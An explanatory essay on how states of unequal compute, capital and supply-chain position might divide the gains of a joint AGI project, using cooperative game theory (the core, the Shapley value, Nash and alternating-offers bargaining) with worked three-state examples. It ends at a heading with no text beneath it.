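# Side payments and the division of gains among unequal states in a joint AGI project

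## What would the states in a joint AGI project be dividing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, lead its development today. In a joint AGI project, several governments would fund and oversee the development together. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe recommends this kind of pooling to "middle powers", states that lack the computing power to build rival models. Some people call the idea a CERN for AI, after the European particle-physics laboratory that many states fund. A wider project could include the United States, China or both.

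The members would contribute very different things, and each would want something in return. Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups form and share what they gain, provides useful terms for describing this exchange. A coalition is any group of states that act together, and its worth is the total value they can secure by doing so. A state's solo option is what it can secure by leaving and acting alone. A side payment is anything of value that a member receives to make joining or staying worthwhile, such as money, equity, computing power, use of the models or work contracts.

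Suppose one state would earn 6 alone and another 2, while together they would earn 10, all of it as profit for companies in the first state. The second state then has no reason to join, even though the project would raise their combined earnings. If the first state pays it 3, they end up with 7 and 3, and both do better than they would apart. With AGI, most of the difficulty comes from the size of the inequalities and from the unusual things that states could use as payment.

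### How unequal the members would be

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, has the best records. Miailhe gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, but names no source. The American and Chinese figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which used public records of about 500 machines and added up the performance of those running in March 2025. It gives a total for the EU but no percentage. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note from the US Federal Reserve, gives the EU 4.8 percent, the United States 74 percent and China 14 percent. It uses data up to July 2025 from Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the dataset.

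These shares come from a sample that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though they think the split between countries is about right. China's share also depends on how capacity is measured. The 15 percent figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which also credit chips for faster, less precise arithmetic, the sample includes 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the EU. This measure raises the American lead over China from just under five to one to nearly eight to one.

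Newer figures from customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, put 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same October 2026 release, puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The report wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, so this number deserves some caution. The earlier newspaper figures were 75 percent for the United States, which is still close, and 15 percent for China, which now looks high. Any figure for China is uncertain because Epoch's estimate of the chips smuggled in through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and its median would make up about a third of the country's compute.

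Most states have no data centres fit for advanced AI development. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) counted 32 countries with such centres and more than 150 without. Shares of computing capacity can also change quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a state that added no chips for a year would see its share fall to less than a third of what it was. A division based on today's shares could therefore be out of date before states ratify it.

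Smaller states might want partners because staying near the leading edge is expensive. xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, had about \$7 billion of hardware. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about \$600 million each. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate the trend to a \$200 billion machine in 2030, with perhaps \$90 billion more for the building, though they expect electricity to be an obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of the leading edge is multiplying by between 2 and 3.5 each year. Haag reports that private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 was roughly \$50 billion in the whole EU, \$28 billion in the United Kingdom and \$6 billion in Japan. One machine in 2030 could therefore cost several times the EU's twelve-year total.

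In the United States the same total exceeded \$470 billion. How far China trails on capital depends heavily on what one counts. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at \$285.9 billion for the United States and \$12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to one. But OECD figures reproduced by Haag put total venture capital in AI start-ups from 2012 to 2024 at \$598 billion and \$276 billion, a ratio closer to two to one. Much Chinese money also comes through local government funds, which invested roughly \$184 billion in AI-related firms over a decade. A negotiator who relied on the 23-to-one ratio would badly underestimate how well China could do outside a joint project.

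Talent is harder to measure. The best available comparison uses the skills people list on their LinkedIn profiles. With the world average set at 1, AI skills appear at a rate of 2.6 in the United States, 1.4 in the United Kingdom, 1.3 in Canada and Germany, 1.2 in France and 0.9 in Italy. Haag's table omits China and doesn't show how many people in each country have these skills. Output is a cruder measure of talent. American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable models in Epoch's records and trained 18 of the 25 largest.

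The ranking of states changes for some inputs. China has about 3,200 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity, compared with 1,293 in the United States. A ranking by compute or capital also leaves out what Taiwan could contribute to a project or withhold from it, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

These national totals obscure who owns the assets. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The US government cannot pledge those chips to a joint project as it could pledge an army base. It would have to buy or rent them, or compel the companies to provide them. Location is even weaker evidence of what a government controls. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions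 in the AI supply chain, only one of which is on Swiss territory. In Vietnam, domestic firms account for one position and the territory hosts four. The report notes that neither kind of link shows that the government controls anything.

### What a state could hand over

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, define benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's economic and societal benefits. They sort the possible payments into three types. A state or company can share the resources for developing AI (compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model). It can share access to finished systems through applications, paid interfaces or openly released models. Or it can share financial proceeds, such as a portion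 of profits or tax revenue.

Two of the motives they discuss concern growth and self-determination in poorer countries rather than holding a coalition together. Under the remaining motive, a leading state shares benefits to win partners and get its rules accepted, which is very close to a side payment. A bargain between governments would also include things the typology leaves out, above all votes in running the project and promises of military protection. Work contracts fit the typology only partly, since they provide jobs and know-how as well as money.

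What matters for a bargain is how each of these behaves once a state tries to give it away.

| Payment | GovAI's category | In any amount? | Does the giver still have it? | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or a share of profits | Financial proceeds | Yes | No | Not what it has paid; it can stop later instalments |
| Equity | Financial proceeds | Nearly | No | Only by buying or seizing it |
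| Chips | Resources | Yes, chip by chip | No | Hardly, after delivery |
| Time on the giver's machines | Resources | Yes | No, while the other state is using it | Yes |
| Use of a model through an interface | Access | Yes | Yes, less the chips that serve it | Yes |
| A copy of the model, or the training method | Access or resources | No, it comes whole | Yes | No |
| Work contracts | Partly financial | In lumps | No | When they expire |
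| Votes | None | In lumps | No, each new vote dilutes the others | Only by changing the treaty |
| Security guarantee | None | No | Largely | Yes, perhaps when it matters most |

Chips and models differ widely in this table. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, 2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, with new factories years away. A state that sends chips abroad therefore has fewer for itself. A trained model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy. Running the copy takes chips, however, so even generous access to a model uses some of the scarce chip supply.

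Whoever provides access to a model can easily withdraw it, as the events of June 2026 showed. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Model access is therefore something like a lease, and a state offered it as its share of a joint project should account for the risk of losing it when valuing the offer.

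The recipient is safest with a copy of the model or the know-how to train one, because nobody can take either back. For the same reason, a leading state will be slow to share them. In a shorter article under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that shared resources can spread dangerous technology and slow down work at the frontier. Money doesn't carry these dangers and gives recipients the most freedom, but it may do little for a government that wants a part in the development.

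### Why the theory starts with money

Game theorists usually begin with the easiest case, transferable utility, in which members can pass value to one another in any amount and without loss, and a unit is worth as much to the receiver as to the giver. A coalition's worth is then a single number. If N is the full set of members and v(N) is their worth together, the members can reach any shares x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on that add up to v(N). If one state is 5 short of what it needs to stay, another can give it 5. Without transferable utility, analysts would have to list every combination of outcomes that each coalition could bring about, and it would be much harder to tell who would gain by leaving.

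Cash from a project that sells services comes fairly close to this ideal, but other parts of the bargain do not. A government that fears a rival's AGI may refuse any sum of money, in which case its security can't be traded for cash. Votes can't be divided as finely as money. Companies own most of the assets, so a government that promises a share of the profits must first obtain those profits by taxing the companies or investing in them. Models also depart from the ideal because they can be copied. A state can give another state a model and keep its own copy, so the total gain grows as members share it, unless the giver loses by having a stronger rival.

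I would still begin with the simple version, because it is the favourable case for most of these payments. If money that moves freely cannot keep a group of states together, money that is partly lost in transfer or arrives late is unlikely to. Copying is the one exception, because it can make the total larger.

### Three states and a hundred units

A small example of the bargaining involves a Leader with most of the compute, a Challenger with a weaker programme of its own, and a Supplier whose firms make equipment that advanced chip factories need. The numbers are invented for illustration. They do not come from the compute shares above, and the unit could be any sum of money.

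| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| Leader alone | 50 |
| Challenger alone | 10 |
| Supplier alone | 0 |
| Leader and Challenger | 70 |
| Leader and Supplier | 80 |
| Challenger and Supplier | 40 |
| All three | 100 |

The three states secure 60 in total if they work separately and 100 if they work together, so cooperation adds 40. Every merger in the table produces more than its parts did separately, so the full project is the best outcome for the group as a whole, and the states have only their shares to dispute. The table also assumes that each coalition's worth stays the same whatever the states outside it do.

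A state's solo option is separate from the value it adds to others, and the members can disagree about which one its share should reflect. The Supplier can build nothing alone, so its solo option is 0, but it adds 30 to any coalition it joins. It raises the Leader's total from 50 to 80, the Challenger's from 10 to 40, and their combined total from 70 to 100. The Challenger has a higher solo option of 10 but adds only 20 to the Leader, with or without the Supplier.

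An equal split would give each state 33⅓, and the Leader would refuse because it can have 50 by walking out. If the states instead agreed on 60 for the Leader and 20 for each of the others, who pays whom would depend on which state receives the revenue first. If the project sells its services mainly from the Leader's data centres, the Leader might start with 85 and the Challenger with 15, and the Leader would then pay 5 to the Challenger and 20 to the Supplier. But the Supplier could instead collect its 20 in advance by charging a higher price for its machines. The division would be the same, but no payment to the Supplier would appear in the project's accounts.

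## When is there a division that no state or group of states would leave?

In the three-state example, no state or pair of states could do better by leaving a division that gives 60 to the Leader and 20 to each of the others. Each state receives more than it could make alone. The Leader and the Challenger together receive 80 and could make only 70 without the Supplier. The Leader and the Supplier together receive 80, and the Challenger and the Supplier receive 40, which is what each pair could make on its own.

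Game theorists call the set of all such divisions the core. A division is in the core if its shares add up to v(N), the worth of the full membership, and the members of every coalition T, including each state on its own, together receive at least v(T). A division can meet these conditions without being fair, because they concern only whether any state or group could do better elsewhere. The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959, as Serrano (2007) recounts in *Cooperative Games*.

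### The core of the three-state example

Let L, C and S stand for the shares of the Leader, the Challenger and the Supplier. The core then consists of every division that satisfies:

- L + C + S = 100
- L ≥ 50, C ≥ 10, S ≥ 0
- L + C ≥ 70, L + S ≥ 80, C + S ≥ 40

The conditions on pairs set a ceiling on each share. The Challenger and the Supplier need at least 40 between them, so the Leader can have at most 60. Similarly, the Challenger can have at most 20 and the Supplier at most 30. Each ceiling equals the amount the state adds by joining the other two. If it took more than that, the other two would do better without it.

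The ceilings also set the least each state can receive. If the Challenger and the Supplier take their maximums of 20 and 30, the Leader gets the remaining 50. The same subtraction leaves at least 10 for the Challenger and 20 for the Supplier.

| State | Solo option | Least in the core | Most in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Challenger | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Supplier | 0 | 20 | 30 |

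The Supplier is sure of 20 even though it can build nothing alone. Suppose it got 15, the Challenger got 20 and the third state got 65. The Challenger and the Supplier would then have 35 between them, but they could leave and make 40 together.

The states' maximums of 60, 20 and 30 add up to 110, so together they have to give up 10. The core contains every way of dividing that loss among them. If one state gives up all 10, the result is 50–20–30, 60–10–30 or 60–20–20. On a diagram, these are the corners of a triangle. *1-convex transferable utility games, a reappraisal* (Dehez, 2021) examines a class of games whose cores all have this regular shape. At the centre of the triangle each state gives up 3⅓, which leaves 56⅔ for the Leader, 16⅔ for the Challenger and 26⅔ for the Supplier.

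Each state's share can therefore vary by 10 units within the core. To settle on one division, the states need to bargain or adopt a further rule, such as the Shapley value, which pays each member according to its average contribution.

### How to tell whether a core exists

Adding the three conditions on pairs gives a quick check. Each state belongs to two pairs, so the left-hand sides add up to twice the total, or 200. If the worths of the three pairs added up to more than 200, no division could satisfy all three conditions. Here they add up to 70 + 80 + 40 = 190.

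Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, independently showed that any game with transferable utility has a core if and only if it is "balanced". Serrano explains the term by supposing that each state divides its year among several coalitions, and that a coalition produces value only while all its members are working in it. The game is balanced if no such timetable produces more than all the states would by working together all year. In the example, each state could spend half the year in each of its two pairs. The pairs would then make 35, 40 and 20, a total of 95, which is less than the 100 that all the states would make together.

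For three players, the test consists of five inequalities, which Dehez and Pacini (2024) set out in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*. The first requires that the three solo values add up to no more than the worth of the whole group. The next three require the same of each pair's worth plus the third state's solo value. In the example, these four sums are 60, 70, 90 and 90. The fifth is the inequality on pairs, and it is the only one that can fail when no merger loses value.

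It is easy to see why a game that fails one of these inequalities has no core, but harder to prove that a game that satisfies them all has one. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva proved this with linear-programming duality and Shapley with the geometry of convex cones.

The list of inequalities is finite for any number of players, as *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) notes, but it grows quickly as players are added. According to *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024), its first author and two colleagues generated the full list for up to seven players. A computer can check a particular game without that list, but it needs the worth of every coalition as input. Twenty states can form more than a million coalitions, and nobody could estimate that many values for a technology that does not exist yet. Any realistic calculation would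 have to group the states into a few blocs.

One kind of game that always passes is the convex game, in which a state adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Moldovanu and Winter describe this as increasing returns to scale for cooperation. The three-state example isn't convex, because the Leader adds 80 to the Supplier alone but only 60 to the Supplier and the Challenger together. It adds less to the pair because the Challenger can already use some of the Supplier's equipment. In *Multi-Player Allocations in the Presence of Diminishing Marginal Contributions*, Leng, Luo and Liang (2020) study games in which members add less to larger groups, and find that these games have a core only under a further condition.

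A RAND memorandum that Shubik co-wrote covers games in which participants trade goods and each extra unit of a good is worth no more to them than the one before. These games also always have a core. A project that pooled chips and equipment might come close to this if each increase in computing power brought a smaller benefit than the last. A core would no longer be guaranteed if AGI required a machine of some minimum size, since the last few chips needed would then be worth far more than the first.

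Dehez and Pacini study three-player games, treating all possible gains from pairing as equally likely, as long as no merger loses value. Their figures imply that five in six of these games have a core, and that only 30 percent of the games with a core are convex. States' actual gains are not random draws, so these proportions are not the odds for an AGI project.

### Does a strong solo option empty the core?

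When the leading state's option of working alone improves, it can gain a stronger claim on the gains from a joint AGI project without leaving it. Suppose the Leader could make 55 alone instead of 50. Its range in the core narrows to between 55 and 60, and the project still holds together. If the Leader could make 60 alone, it must get exactly 60, and the other two divide the remaining 40, with 10 to 20 for the Challenger and 20 to 30 for the Supplier.

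The core is empty if the Leader could make more than 60 alone. For example, if it could make 65, it would refuse anything less, and the other two states would refuse a combined share of less than the 40 they could make together. These claims add up to 105, but the project makes only 100.

But by the same sum, the three states would now produce 5 more apart than together, so there is no reason to hold the joint project together unless it has some benefit that the table leaves out, such as a lower risk of accidents. The Leader may also overestimate what going alone is worth. In the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms cannot keep racing in equilibrium if the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits is high enough.

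The less the Challenger and the Supplier could make together, the stronger the Leader can become before the core disappears. If they could make only 20, the Leader's solo value could rise to 80 before the claims exceeded the joint project's value of 100. A stable division can therefore exist even when the Leader is far ahead, as long as the Leader's solo value plus what the others could make without it is no more than the value of the joint project.

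### Strong pairs are a different problem

The core can also disappear while every solo option stays the same. Suppose the Leader's solo value is 50 again, but the Leader and the Supplier could make 85 together instead of 80, and the Challenger and the Supplier 50 instead of 40. The pairs' worths now add up to 205, more than twice the 100 that all three make together. The ceilings fall to 50 for the Leader and 15 for the Challenger and stay at 30 for the Supplier, a total of 95. Any division of the full 100 therefore gives at least one state more than it adds, and the other two could do better without that state.

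This time the project isn't wasteful. No way of splitting up the three states produces more than 100, though the Leader alone and the other two together would match it. The difficulty is that any agreement leaves some pair with a reason to make a separate deal, and each separate deal leaves an opening for another:

| Arrangement | Leader | Challenger | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three work together | 50 | 15 | 35 |
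| The Leader and the Challenger leave | 53 | 17 | 0 |
| The Supplier wins over the Leader | 55 | 10 | 30 |
| The Challenger wins over the Supplier | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| The Leader wins over the Challenger | 51 | 19 | 0 |

In each step, both states making the new deal gain. After the last row, the Supplier could approach the Leader again, and the cycle would continue. Serrano describes a game with an empty core as one of "strong instability".

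Now that the Supplier has better alternatives, no division is stable. The most it could claim without driving the others away is still 30, because they can still make 70 without it.

Sometimes every division gives some group a reason to leave, even when no state could gain anything alone. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example with three players who are worth nothing alone, while any two are worth three quarters of what all three could make. Each player therefore adds only a quarter of the total, and if it received more than that, the other two would do better without it. Three shares of at most a quarter cover only three quarters of the total, so however the whole is divided, some pair would gain by leaving. A treaty negotiator who checked only whether each government would leave by itself would miss this danger.

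### When the project needs one particular state

A project always has a core if one state is indispensable (a "veto player" in game theory) and adding a member never reduces the total gains. The members could give all the gains to the indispensable state, and no group without it could do better by leaving.

A variant of the original example shows what this means for the others. In it, the Challenger and the Supplier can make nothing without the Leader, separately or together, but the Challenger still adds 20 to the other two and the Supplier still adds 30. This is what Guardiola and Meca (2025) call a big-boss game in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players in Big Boss games*. In the core of such a game, each weak player gets between zero and what it adds. The Challenger can therefore get 0 to 20, the Supplier 0 to 30, and the Leader 50 to 100. At the midpoint, each weak player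 gets half of what it adds, so the Leader gets 75, the Challenger 10 and the Supplier 15.

In the original example, the two weaker states could be sure of 40 between them because they could have worked together without the Leader. A fallback project among the weaker states could therefore be worth having even if they never used it.

The weaker states do worst when they can replace one another. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) considers a vote that passes only with the support of player one and at least one of players two and three. Players two and three compete to provide the second vote by accepting smaller and smaller shares. In the core, player one takes the whole surplus.

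*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) sets out an even simpler rule for all-or-nothing projects. The core is empty unless at least one member is indispensable, and the indispensable members take everything, in whatever proportions they agree on. Suppose AGI were a prize that coalitions either win outright or miss. If any two of three states could win it, no division would be stable. If the Leader and the Supplier were both indispensable, the Challenger would get nothing in any stable division.

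Even a project with an indispensable member may have no stable division if admitting the others costs too much. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) models households and firms that can share electricity only through a company that manages the exchange. The game always has a core when joining is free, but with fixed admission fees it may have none, because a smaller group may then be worth more than the full one. An AGI project could face similar costs if each new member required security vetting or another secure site.

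### Repairing an empty core

When a core exists, the margin by which a coalition's combined share exceeds what it could secure on its own shows how close its members are to leaving. Bigi and colleagues define the least core as the divisions that make the smallest of these margins as large as possible. In the original example this is the centre of the triangle, 56⅔–16⅔–26⅔, where each pair is 3⅓ better off inside the project. The project could therefore underestimate what a pair can secure on its own by up to 3⅓ without giving that pair a reason to leave.

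In the example with strong pairs, the best possible margin is negative. A division of 51⅔ for the Leader, 16⅔ for the Challenger and 31⅔ for the Supplier leaves each pair 1⅔ short of its alternative, and no other division makes the largest shortfall smaller. The project would still hold together if any pair that left had to forfeit at least 1⅔, which the members could arrange by posting deposits.

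*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) mentions leaving costs of this kind and also a second remedy, a subsidy from outside. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that gives the game a core. The members receive it only if nobody leaves. With strong pairs, the shares must add up to at least half of 205, or 102.5, so the subsidy is 2.5. The pairs must then receive exactly 70, 85 and 50, and the only division that does this is:

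- 52.5 for the Leader
- 17.5 for the Challenger
- 32.5 for the Supplier

The 2.5 has to come from a government, fund or company that would benefit from the project without belonging to it, because a side payment between members would only redistribute the same 100.

With the Leader at 65, the subsidy would have to be 5. The outsider would then be paying three states to stay together when they could gain the same 5 units by separating. That makes sense only if the outsider values joint development for some other reason.

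Some projects need larger subsidies. If any two of three states could win an all-or-nothing prize worth 100, every pair would need a combined share of 100 to stay, so the three shares would have to total 150 and the subsidy would be 50. For projects in which merging groups never loses value, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the necessary subsidy, called the cost of stability, never exceeds (√n − 1) times the project's worth, where n is the number of members. With nine members, that limit is twice the project's worth. Most projects need much less, but for large memberships the limit can't be lowered by much.

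### Are the threats to leave believable?

Under the core, every profitable departure counts as a serious threat, and leaving is assumed to have no drawbacks. But governments that left an AGI project would need time to build a new one, their new partners might let them down, and the states they had left might retaliate.

These objections matter much less when the core is not empty. If the estimates of what coalitions are worth are right, a division in the core withstands every possible threat to leave, including the smaller number that states would really carry out. An empty core is weaker evidence that the project would break up, since states might not carry out their threats.

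Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, partly defends the concept. He counts a group's threat to leave only if the group would not itself lose members to a further credible departure, and he proves that this restriction leaves the core unchanged. If part of a departing group could do better still by splitting off, that part could have left the original project in the first place, so discarding the larger group's threat doesn't save the agreement.

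Ray's argument covers further splits within the departing group, but not offers from the states left behind. In the table of successive deals, the Challenger leaves the full project to raise its share from 15 to 17. The Supplier then wins over the Leader, leaving the Challenger with 10. A Challenger that foresaw this might have stayed. Vohra (2017), in joint work, discusses theories in which states judge a move by where the chain of departures would end. Under a looser concept, the bargaining set, an objection doesn't count if another member can answer it with a counter-offer. According to *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, the bargaining set is never empty. In the example, it includes the division of 51⅔, 16⅔ and 31⅔.

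The definition of the core also assumes that departing states can carry out whatever split they agree on. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Unbinding Core for Coalitional Form Games*, drop this assumption. They count a departure only if the leavers would benefit under every possible division of the proceeds, which makes the core larger.

Unreliable partners can have a similar effect, as *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) shows for all-or-nothing games. In the earlier example, any two of three states could win a prize of 100. If each state has an independent 75 percent chance of delivering its part, a pair is worth about 56, because both members must deliver. All three together are worth about 84, because the third state serves as a reserve if one fails. The pairs' worths now add up to exactly twice the worth of all three, so an equal split is just stable. At any lower reliability,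 it is stable with a margin.

States left behind may try to stop a departure too. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, surveys models of how coalitions form and finds that they yield exactly the core only if the rules restrict what non-members can do about a departure or the departure leaves them unharmed. Neither is likely in an AGI project. When the Leader and the Challenger leave in the example, the Supplier's share falls from 35 to nothing, so it has a strong reason to interfere.

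Leaving would also hurt some states more than others. A Leader that hosts the project's data centres could leave with most of the machines, while a Challenger that relied on them would lose access. The core therefore reflects the Leader's threats to leave more accurately than those of the weaker states.

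## Should shares follow what a state contributes or what it could threaten?

The core of the three-state example leaves 10 units undecided. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule would settle the division by giving each state a share based on what it adds to the others. John Nash's 1950 rule gives each state what it would have if the talks failed, then divides the additional gains from agreement. Both would give the Leader most of the total, but they differ on the share of the Supplier, which adds a great deal to its partners but can do nothing alone.

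### Paying each state for what it adds

Suppose the states join the project one at a time, and each receives what it adds to the total. The Supplier would then get 30 if any other state had already joined and nothing if it came first. Shapley removed this luck by averaging what each state receives over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Leader | Challenger | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, Challenger, Supplier | 50 | 20 | 30 |
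| Leader, Supplier, Challenger | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Challenger, Leader, Supplier | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Challenger, Supplier, Leader | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Supplier, Leader, Challenger | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Supplier, Challenger, Leader | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 20 | 20 |

With more states the list of orders becomes very long, and it is easier to work from coalitions. For a project with n members, the Shapley value of state i is:

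φᵢ = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every coalition T that does not include state i, and t is the number of states in T. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of T arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to T. The Leader's value is therefore ⅓ × 50 + ⅙ × 60 + ⅙ × 80 + ⅓ × 60 = 60. *The Shapley value for a fair division of group discounts* gives both versions of the calculation for customers who earn a discount by coordinating their cooling.

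Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full membership.
- Symmetry: two states that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a state that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the states run two projects, a state's share of the two together is the sum of its shares in each.

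Additivity looks like bookkeeping, but without it the members could change their shares by moving work from one set of accounts to another.

The resulting division of 60–20–20 is only just in the core, at the corner that is worst for the Supplier. If the Leader could make 60 alone instead of 50, the Shapley division would become 63⅓–18⅓–18⅓. The Challenger and the Supplier would then get 36⅔ between them, but they could make 40 by leaving. Even a rise from 50 to 51 would take the Shapley division out of the core, because the Leader already gets the most that the core allows. Stable divisions would still exist in both cases, but Shapley's rule would no longer pick one. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) notes that the Shapley value is always in the core of a convex game, but the three-state example isn't convex.

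### Dividing what agreement adds

Nash considered two bargainers who each know what they will receive if they fail to agree. These payoffs are the threat point. He required that the agreement waste nothing, treat identical bargainers identically, and not depend on the units either bargainer uses to measure its payoff. He also required that the agreement stay the same if an option the bargainers had not chosen became unavailable. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the threat point.

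If the threat point is the three states' solo options, the product is (L − 50) × (C − 10) × (S − 0), and the shares must add up to 100. The three factors then add up to 40, the gain from cooperation, and their product is largest when they are equal. Each state therefore gets a third of the gain on top of its solo option, which gives the Leader 63⅓, the Challenger 23⅓ and the Supplier 13⅓. The product is about 2,370, compared with 2,000 for the Shapley division.

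This division is outside the core, where the Supplier always gets at least 20. The Supplier and the Challenger together receive 36⅔ but could make 40, and the Supplier and the Leader receive 76⅔ but could make 80. Nash's rule accounts for neither threat because it uses only the solo options and the total, not what each pair could make.

Ignoring the pairs is reasonable in what Chessa and colleagues call a pure bargaining problem, where only the full membership creates any gain. If no pair in the example could make more together than its members could separately, Shapley's rule would also give 63⅓–23⅓–13⅓. The two rules disagree here only because pairs could gain by working together. States that could not realistically set up a smaller project would have little reason to prefer one rule to the other.

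Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 to Nash's condition about unavailable options. Suppose the Challenger could not use more than 30 in total, so that its gain could never exceed 20. Nash's shares would stay the same, because they give the Challenger a gain of only 13⅓. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each party's gain is proportional to the most it could gain. These maximums would be 40, 20 and 40, so the division would change to 66–18–16. Without the limit on the Challenger, all three maximums are 40 and the two rules agree.

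Nash's rule can also leave states worse off if they negotiate as a bloc, as members of the European Union might. If the Challenger and the Supplier sent one delegation, and the bloc's threat point were still the 10 they could make separately, the rule would divide the gain of 40 into two parts instead of three. The Leader would get 70 and the bloc 30, which is 6⅔ less than its members would have got by negotiating separately. Game theorists, following the economist John Harsanyi, call this the joint-bargaining paradox.

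In the example, the paradox disappears if the bloc has a real alternative. The Challenger and the Supplier could make 40 together, and with that as the bloc's threat point, cooperation with the Leader adds only 10. The two sides split that 10 equally, which gives the bloc 45. The weaker states would therefore need their fallback project in place before they agreed to bargain as a bloc.

### Threats that a state would not carry out

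Nash's conditions describe an outcome but not the bargaining that leads to it. In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model of 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to divide something that loses value with each round of delay. Suppose it loses 10 percent per round. A party that refuses an offer can make the next proposal, so the proposer must offer it 90 percent of what a proposer gets. If x is the proposer's share, then x = 1 − 0.9x, which makes x about 53 percent. As the loss from delay shrinks, the split approaches half and half. If one party is more patient, it gets more.

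Solo options have a different effect in the alternating-offers model than under Nash's rule. Suppose the Leader and the Supplier bargain over the 80 they could make together. Nash's rule gives the Leader the 50 it could make alone plus half of the remaining 30, or 65. In the alternating-offers model, the two would split the 80 equally if neither could leave. Because the Leader can make 50 alone, the Supplier must raise its offer from 40 to 50, but it has no reason to offer more, so it keeps 30. If the Leader could make only 30 alone, its threat to leave would not be credible, and each would get 40.

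Under the outside-option principle, a state's solo option matters only if it is better than the share the state would have bargained for without it. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky explained in 1986 when this principle applies. If a party can get the alternative only by leaving the talks for good, the alternative only sets a minimum for its share. If the party receives the alternative's payoff while the talks continue, or if the talks might collapse by accident, that payoff belongs in the threat point.

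The distinction matters for a leading state because its companies would probably keep training and selling their own models during negotiations. The state would then get much of the value of a solo programme while still negotiating, so Nash's rule would be the better guide. The outside-option principle would fit better if the state had to pause its own programme while it negotiated.

With three states the principle is only an analogy, because alternating offers among three parties can support many outcomes. The Leader's 50 is more than an equal share of 33⅓, so the Leader gets exactly 50 and the others split the rest equally, receiving 25 each. The Challenger's solo option of 10 has no effect. But the Leader and the Supplier could make 80 as a pair, which is more than the 75 they receive under this division.

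That weakness is easy to fix by also counting what pairs of states could make. The division closest to equality that no state or pair would leave is 50–20–30. The table compares all these divisions, with shares in the order Leader–Challenger–Supplier, along with the centre of the core.

| Rule | Leader could make 50 alone | In the core? | Leader could make 60 alone | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
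| Equal split | 33⅓–33⅓–33⅓ | No | 33⅓–33⅓–33⅓ | No |
| Shapley value | 60–20–20 | Yes | 63⅓–18⅓–18⅓ | No |
| Nash, with solo options as threat point | 63⅓–23⅓–13⅓ | No | 70–20–10 | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 63⅓–23⅓–13⅓ | No | 70–20–10 | No |
| Outside options of single states | 50–25–25 | No | 60–20–20 | Yes |
| Outside options of states and pairs | 50–20–30 | Yes | 60–20–20 | Yes |
| Centre of the core | 56⅔–16⅔–26⅔ | Yes | 60–15–25 | Yes |

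The Supplier's share when the Leader could make 50 alone ranges from 13⅓ to 33⅓, although every row uses the same seven numbers.

### What people do in the laboratory

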